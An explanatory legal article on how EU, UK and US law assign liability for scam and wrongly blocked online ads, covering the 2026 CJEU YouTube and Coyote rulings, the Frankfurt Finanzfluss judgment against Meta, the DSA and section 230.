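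A regional court sided with Google because it considered YouTube a host. AGCOM appealed to the Council of State, which put two questions to the Court of Justice in case C-421/24. kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026) reproduces the judgment of 16 July 2026 in full.

The Court rejected AGCOM's argument that Google couldn't use the hosting exemption at all because the E-Commerce Directive excludes gambling. It held that the directive does exclude gambling ads, but that storing a video is the same activity whatever the video shows. A platform can therefore rely on the exemption for a casino's ad, even though the casino can't rely on the country-of-origin principle.

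The other question was whether Google had been neutral. Spike belonged to the YouTube Partner Programme, in which Google shares advertising revenue with creators who have enough subscribers and viewing hours. Before accepting a channel, Google examines its main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and data such as titles and descriptions. Google argued that it was a passive host and that creators joined simply by accepting a standard contract.

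The Court held that such an examination gives a platform specific knowledge of a channel's essential content. This is true whether software or a person carries out the examination, and even if nobody watches every video. Google therefore could not claim the exemption as a neutral host.

The Court also listed ways a platform can learn about illegal content without losing the exemption. It may come across an illegal video by chance or hear about one from someone else, because the exemption exists for platforms that find out and then act. It may also run software that searches for illegal content. The partner review was different because it went beyond the standard checks on all videos to assess originality and quality, and Google used the result to decide whom to pay.

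A footnote in the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Multimedia platforms* (2026), seems to go much further than the judgment. According to the footnote, a platform can't rely on the exemption even if automation keeps it unaware of the content, because it has already defined by algorithm how and in what order the content appears. Read alone, this would exclude almost every service that ranks content. The judgment is narrower because it requires the algorithm to determine what people see in the interest of the operator or its service, and to do more than categorise and index content. The Court also decided Google's case on knowledge, so it didn't have to rule on whether YouTube's algorithm amounts to control. The press release is an unofficial document that does not bind the Court.

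The case returns to the Council of State, which must verify whether Google could reasonably have been unaware that the channels were mainly about gambling and contained ads for it. The Court of Justice's ruling makes this hard for Google to argue, but the case is not yet decided. Google may also be able to contest the amount of the fine, since Italy's Constitutional Court ruled against the fixed €50,000 minimum in October.

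### Is an ad auction a form of control?

The idea that an algorithm can amount to control comes from a judgment the Court gave a month earlier. One of the companies involved was Coyote System, a French firm whose navigation service shares drivers' reports of roadside checks with other drivers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), a provider exercises control if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in which order of priority it passes information on. Knowledge and control are separate grounds for losing the exemption, so a platform can lose it for an ad that none of its employees has seen.

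Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* concludes that the Court has largely removed the exemption. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* reads the judgment more narrowly and stresses that a platform may still use ranking or recommendation algorithms without automatically losing its protection. The Court left the French court to decide whether Coyote's algorithm amounted to control. The judgment interprets the old directive, but De Bandt and IRIS's *CJEU* expect it to matter for the DSA.

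The narrow reading leaves some room for a search function that helps users find each other's posts, but much less for paid ads. An auction chooses an ad partly by how much the platform expects to earn from it, which is hard to describe as indexing for the user's convenience. But *Google France* concerned paid ads whose order Google controlled, and the Court did not treat payment as decisive. Neither of the 2026 cases involved an ad auction, so the Court has not explained how to reconcile the old and new judgments for ad auctions.

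On 16 September 2026, the Frankfurt Regional Court applied the new test to an auction and ruled against Meta. The case was brought by the company behind Finanzfluss, a financial education channel, and its founder Thomas Kehl. Scammers had used their name, logo and pictures in ads that drew people into private chat groups with fake investments. Finanzfluss reported more than 1,000 ads from over 300 accounts. Kehl told Scheibchen (2026), in *„Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher“*, that one victim had lost about €50,000.

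Meta argued that it was a neutral host and had not known about the individual ads. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*, the court answered that Meta actively orders what users see through its ad auction and feed ranking. The claimants had sent Meta almost 260 reports in August 2024 alone, but identical or equivalent ads kept appearing, and Meta took up to 62 days to delete some of them. Meta might therefore have had trouble even if the exemption for neutral hosts had been available, because it requires quick removal after notice.

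*Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court ordered Meta to stop distributing the fake ads, pay damages and disclose how many views each ad got and how much Meta earned from it. Meta faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. The court rejected the more broadly worded parts of the claim and limited its ban to specific examples and variations with the same core. The judgment is not final, and Meta can challenge it in the Higher Regional Court.

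To obey this order, Meta needs a rule that detects Kehl's face and name and the Finanzfluss brand, including variants such as "finanzfluss499" and "finanz_fluss", not a model that can identify fraud. Finanzfluss never advertises, which makes this easier because any ad presented as coming from it is fake. But a filter that blocked every ad containing Kehl's name would also block a newspaper's ad for an interview with him.

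### Duties to check before or after a report

EU data protection law can make a platform responsible for an ad even if the platform removes it quickly. In the Russmedia case, someone used a Romanian classifieds site to post an ad that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

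The Court of Justice ruled in December 2025 that the site's operator was itself responsible for how it processed the woman's data. Before publishing an ad, an operator of this kind must identify whether it contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life or health. If it does, the operator must check that the advertiser is the person described. Otherwise it must refuse the ad, unless the person described has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. An operator that breaches these duties cannot rely on the hosting exemption as a defence. The law firm Loschelder (2026) notes that an operator can be responsible without knowing what a particular ad says. The firm expects the ruling to influence a German case on false quotations attributed to the politician Renate Künast on Facebook.

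The duty to check before publication covers only sensitive data, so it doesn't apply to every fake celebrity ad. A picture of Kehl recommending shares is personal data, but it reveals nothing about his health. A fake testimonial attributed to a real cancer patient would more clearly fall under the duty.

Once someone reports an ad, platforms in Germany may have to look for similar ads themselves. In 2025, the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court considered deepfake ads that used the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen. heise's *Doctor wins in court* reports that the court formulated an "active review obligation", which requires Meta to search for equivalent ads once it knows about one, without waiting for another report. EU law forbids governments and courts from making platforms monitor all content, but it allows specific duties like this one.

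A platform can also breach a labelling rule through its own design. In March 2026, the Bamberg Regional Court ruled on a video platform's label for paid promotion in influencers' videos. According to LG Bamberg's *Kennzeichnungspflichten für bezahlte Werbung in Influencer-Videos* (2026), the notice must be clear and visible for the whole video, and the platform must stop publication of videos that aren't transparent enough about their advertising. GvW (2026) adds that the notice must name the sponsor. As of April, GvW did not know whether the platform had appealed. If other courts follow Bamberg, a machine that checks only whether a label exists would pass videos that break the rule.

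### Does more checking create more liability?

Google lost its claim to neutrality because it had looked at the channels. A platform's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to look, which would undermine every method of automated review. Article 7 of the DSA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 7 DSA*, is meant to prevent this. A provider does not lose its exemption from liability "solely because" it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently, or because it takes measures to comply with the law.

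Article 7 did not apply to Google's case, because the events took place before the DSA. It probably wouldn't have protected Google anyway, because Google used the partner review to decide which creators would earn money, and finding illegal content was at most part of the review's purpose.

Ordinary ad review is closer to what Article 7 protects, but it isn't an exact fit. Before accepting money for an ad, a platform checks it against its ad policy, which also covers things like bad grammar and unsuitable landing pages. A court could see this as a search for violations or as a commercial decision about which customers to take. The table shows how the exemption would probably apply to different activities.

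| What the platform does | Likely effect on the hosting exemption |
|---|---|
| Runs a model over all ads to find illegal ones | None by itself |
| Checks a financial advertiser's licence because the law requires it | None by itself |
| Finds an illegal ad and leaves it up | No protection for that ad, because the platform now knows about it |
| Examines a channel before sharing revenue with its creator | Lost for that channel's videos |
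| Writes or improves the ad's text | Probably lost for that ad |
| Selects and ranks ads by auction | Lost, according to the Frankfurt Regional Court, whose judgment isn't final |

Article 7 protects a platform that searches for illegal ads, but the platform still has to act on what it finds. Suppose a model gives an investment ad a 90% chance of being fraudulent, and the platform runs the ad because it blocks only those scoring above 95%. A victim could argue that the platform was aware of facts that made the fraud apparent. It isn't clear whether a probability score amounts to such awareness, and the answer may depend on how accurate the model's scores have been. The risk of liability gives platforms a reason to send high-scoring ads to a reviewer quickly but, unfortunately, also a reason not to calculate or keep the scores.

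The worry seems exaggerated for paid ads. If the Frankfurt court is right, a platform loses the exemption because it runs an auction, whether or not it checks ads. Checking would then leave it liable for fewer illegal ads. If the court is wrong, Article 7 protects most good-faith checks. The risk is more serious for a video service that looks for violations and judges a creator's commercial value in the same review. Such a service could separate the two, but whoever judges the creator's value should still pass on any suspected violation, as Cowper-Coles and Mountain also recommend.

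### The Commission's case against Meta

The exemption concerns liability for particular content. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services as a whole, and they can't avoid this duty by showing they didn't know about an ad.

The Commission relied on that duty on 3 December 2026, when it preliminarily found that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. The Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of deceptive ads were shown billions of times in the EU.

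The Commission says that Meta's risk assessment did not adequately examine tactics such as AI-generated pictures of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment. It also says that Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and that it did not give users adequate tools to report them. The risk had remained largely unchanged over four annual reports.

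The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for example by verifying advertisers. It also suggests sharing warning signs with banks, making it easier to report many ads at once, and giving human reviewers better training and resources. It does not set a maximum error rate, so Meta could comply and still miss some scams.

The Commission drew partly on complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. In the Austrian study of Meta's ads, KommAustria recorded that Meta had already removed 62.4% of the problematic ads when the researchers collected their data, but the ads had still generated more than a billion impressions in the EU.

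ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam ads in the past year. Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, which would be more than $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue of over $200 billion.

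That is well above the roughly $7 billion a year that Meta's staff once attributed to the scam ads with the highest legal risk. But actual fines have been much lower. PPC Land mentions two earlier DSA penalties, €120 million for X and €200 million for the shopping platform Temu. A €200 million fine equals about two weeks of that estimated revenue.

A fine goes to the EU and does not compensate anyone who lost money. Under Article 54 of the DSA, users can claim compensation in a national court, but Il Sole 24 Ore explains that they must prove that the platform's failure caused their loss. A final decision against Meta could make this easier, but a victim would still have to show that better safeguards would have stopped the particular ad they clicked on.

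### The EU's payment rules

Banks may soon be able to recover some of these losses. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. Under the agreement, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and doesn't remove it will be liable to a bank or other payment company that has refunded the victim. Financial advertisers will also have to show the largest platforms and search engines that they are authorised or exempt.

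A bank is better placed than a single victim to bring a claim against a platform, because it can combine many cases, prove what it refunded and keep copies of its reports to the platform. But its claim depends on having refunded the victim, and EU law won't require banks to refund everyone who willingly sends money to a fake investment firm. The agreement includes a transition period, so platforms did not yet have these duties in December 2026.

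### Britain

The UK kept the hosting exemption after Brexit through its 2002 regulations. British courts may take account of the 2026 EU judgments but do not have to follow them. Cowper-Coles and Mountain think a British court might find the judgments persuasive because they build on older cases and interpret the directive on which the British rules are based. It could also decide that the Court of Justice was wrong.

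The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 separately requires the largest social networks and search engines to prevent fraudulent ads, but that duty was still not in force in 2026. *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines* (Lipson, 2026) describes 40 draft measures that the communications regulator Ofcom published in July. Platforms would have to ban fraudsters, stop them from opening new accounts and intercept people who impersonate real businesses. Ofcom plans to publish final rules in 2027. Fines could reach £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater, although Meta has gone to court over how Ofcom calculates them.

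The penalty for unlawful financial promotions is older and harsher. Communicating a financial promotion in breach of section 21 is a criminal offence punishable by up to two years in prison. "Communicate" includes causing someone else to communicate, so the offence could in principle cover a platform as well as the advertiser. Exemptions protect companies that merely transmit or host other people's material. A platform that targets and ranks ads would have to argue that the exemptions still cover it, which raises much the same question as the Frankfurt case.

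An investor who signs an agreement because of an unlawful promotion can usually refuse to honour it and demand the money back. This helps against a real company that failed to get its ad approved, but not against a fraudster who has vanished. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have therefore had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost, and the platform that ran the ad does not contribute.

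### The United States

American law protects platforms more strongly. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, no one may treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This generally holds even if the service knew the content was unlawful, so a platform can ignore a report without losing its protection. Section 230 does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

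Two cases against Meta concern how far section 230 protects platforms from liability for scam ads. In *Calise v. Meta*, two Facebook users said scammers had cheated them through fraudulent ads and Meta had broken a promise in its terms to act against such conduct. In June 2024, a federal appeals court let their contract claims proceed, because a company's own promise is separate from its role as a publisher. It held that section 230 barred their other claims, including negligence. The court did not decide whether Meta had broken a promise.

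Holding platforms liable for breaking their promises could discourage clear ad policies. A platform that promises to remove fraudulent ads faces a greater risk of a lawsuit when it fails than one that promises nothing. In the EU, platforms can't avoid their duties as easily by promising less, because those duties come from legislation.

The other claimant is Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose image appeared in fake crypto ads. Also in June 2024, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss his case against Meta. The judge considered it a disputed question of fact whether Meta's advertising tools had been neutral or had helped to shape the ads, and did not find Meta liable. If Forrest wins on this point, American platforms that generate or optimise ads with AI could face much more litigation.

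Section 230 doesn't exempt a platform from all of its own legal duties. In 2022, a court found that Meta had intentionally broken Washington State's disclosure law for political ads 822 times by failing to hand over information. The content of the ads was irrelevant. The court fined Meta $24.7 million, or $30,000 per violation, and the state's legal costs brought the total to about $35 million. An appeals court upheld the penalty in December 2024 and rejected Meta's argument that the law violated free speech.

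### When a platform blocks a lawful ad

An advertiser whose lawful ad doesn't run has fewer ways to recover its loss. The outcome depends largely on whether the platform misapplied its ad policy or has a policy stricter than the law. If Google refuses an Italian ad for a social casino game, it is applying its published policy correctly and normally owes the advertiser nothing. If Meta rejects a breast cancer screening ad as adult content, it has probably misread its own rules.

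Suppose a clinic in Cologne submits that screening ad for a campaign in October, and Meta rejects it. The clinic can take these steps under the DSA:

1. **Reasons.** Meta must tell the clinic which facts it relied on, which law or term the ad supposedly broke, whether it used automation and how the clinic can object. "Violates our policies" is not enough. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so a spammer can't demand thousands of explanations.
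2. **Complaint.** The clinic has at least six months to complain to Meta free of charge. Meta may use software to help it decide, but qualified staff must supervise the decision, and Meta may not leave it to automation alone. Small companies that run platforms are generally exempt from this step and the next one.
3. **Out-of-court settlement.** The clinic can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body should normally decide within 90 days. If the clinic wins, Meta pays the fees. If it loses, it pays at most a small fee of its own, unless it acted in bad faith. The body's decision isn't binding.
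4. **Court.** The clinic can sue at any point, without completing the other steps.

Software makes nearly all of Meta's initial decisions to remove medical ads. A complaint may therefore be the first time a person considers the ad, provided that the review is more than a formality. In October 2025, however, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users effectively challenge its moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). One objection was that users could not add explanations or evidence to an appeal. The clinic would want to show that the picture comes from a screening programme, since that may decide the case.

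These remedies can restore an ad, but a settlement body's decision in January would come too late for an October campaign. The clinic could ask a court for an urgent order. It could also sue for compensation, but it would have to prove how many patients the ad would have brought in. Platforms' terms usually let them reject any ad and limit their liability, although German courts often refuse to enforce standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the customer.

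German judges have intervened when platforms blocked people without a fair procedure. In 2021, the Federal Court of Justice found parts of Facebook's terms invalid because Facebook had not committed to informing users, giving reasons and letting them respond. The Landgericht Düsseldorf later heard a case from Filmwerkstatt Düsseldorf, a non-profit film organisation whose Facebook account Meta had blocked. CAIDP's *National Court Decision on Facebook* reports that the court found that Meta had abused its dominant market position, because it had given no clear and immediate justification. The court could also hear the case in Germany because it treated the dispute as a matter of competition law.

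Both cases concerned posts and accounts, not rejected ads. The Düsseldorf court relied partly on an EU regulation that protects businesses on online platforms but excludes many pure advertising services. An advertiser could still use the argument about market dominance, at least if it had no realistic alternative to Facebook. That argument would be stronger for a small company whose whole account Meta had suspended than for a large one that had lost one ad out of 500.

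In the United States, the clinic would have little chance of winning. Section 230 protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent or "otherwise objectionable", even if the material is lawful. Many courts also treat refusing to publish something as part of a publisher's role, which section 230 protects separately. Platforms can also argue that the First Amendment protects their choice of what to show. *Calise* suggests a possible contract claim if a platform has clearly promised to run an ad, but standard terms don't include that promise.

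In Europe, a platform therefore faces much more legal risk from running a scam ad than from wrongly rejecting a legitimate one. A scam ad can lead to damages, court penalties and a fine based on worldwide revenue, while a wrongly rejected clinic usually just has its ad restored late. Conventus Law warns that platforms may respond to the loss of the hosting exemption with aggressive automated moderation. More caution would be welcome for investment ads, where Meta has tolerated a great many scams, but it could lead to even more wrongful rejections of women's health ads unless regulators also enforce the rules on giving reasons for rejections and handling complaints.

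### When someone else supplied the rule

A platform may buy its rules or its model from another company. Suppose a supplier's record for Britain omits the ban on mixed gambling offers, and an ad network relying on it runs "Bet £5 to get 20 free spins" for a month. The casino has broken a condition of its licence, and the Gambling Commission can act against it regardless of the result from the network's software. If the network is also liable to the authorities, it can't transfer that liability to the supplier. It can only try to recover the money under their contract, which may limit compensation to something like a year's fees.

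Many networks won't have that option. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under a standard open licence that excludes warranties, so a network that relies on it bears the cost of the model's mistakes. The network also writes the policy it gives the model, so the developer could reasonably blame an error on the policy's wording.

Victims and blocked advertisers usually have no contract with the supplier of the review software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Someone who loses their savings to a scam can't use it, and neither can a casino that loses sales because its ads were blocked. It might help someone who became ill after buying a fake medicine, if they could prove that a defect in the software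 caused the illness.

If a regulator published the Italian ban as a program that left out an exemption, courts would still apply the decree itself. An advertiser that had followed the program would have a good argument against a fine. But if the program had blocked an advertiser's lawful lottery ad, the advertiser would need a specific legal ground to claim its losses from the state.

### Who bears each loss

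The table assumes that the platform made the mistake and that the advertiser did not cause a wrongful block by giving false information.

| | Missed violation | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertiser** | Fines, loss of its licence or claims from victims, if anyone can find it | Lost sales. In the EU, a right to reasons and a human-supervised complaint, but rarely compensation. In the US, almost no remedy |
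| **Platform** | In the EU, damages and fines if it loses the hosting exemption, and up to 6% of turnover for systemic failures. In the UK, similar fines once the new duties apply. In the US, little beyond its own promises and duties | Lost advertising revenue, the cost of handling complaints and, in the EU, the settlement body's fees if it loses |
| **Rule supplier** | Whatever its contract with the platform allows, often up to a cap; usually nothing for an open model | The same |
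| **Viewer** | Stolen money or harm to health, unless a bank refunds the loss or a court awards damages | Missed information or a missed offer, with no realistic claim |
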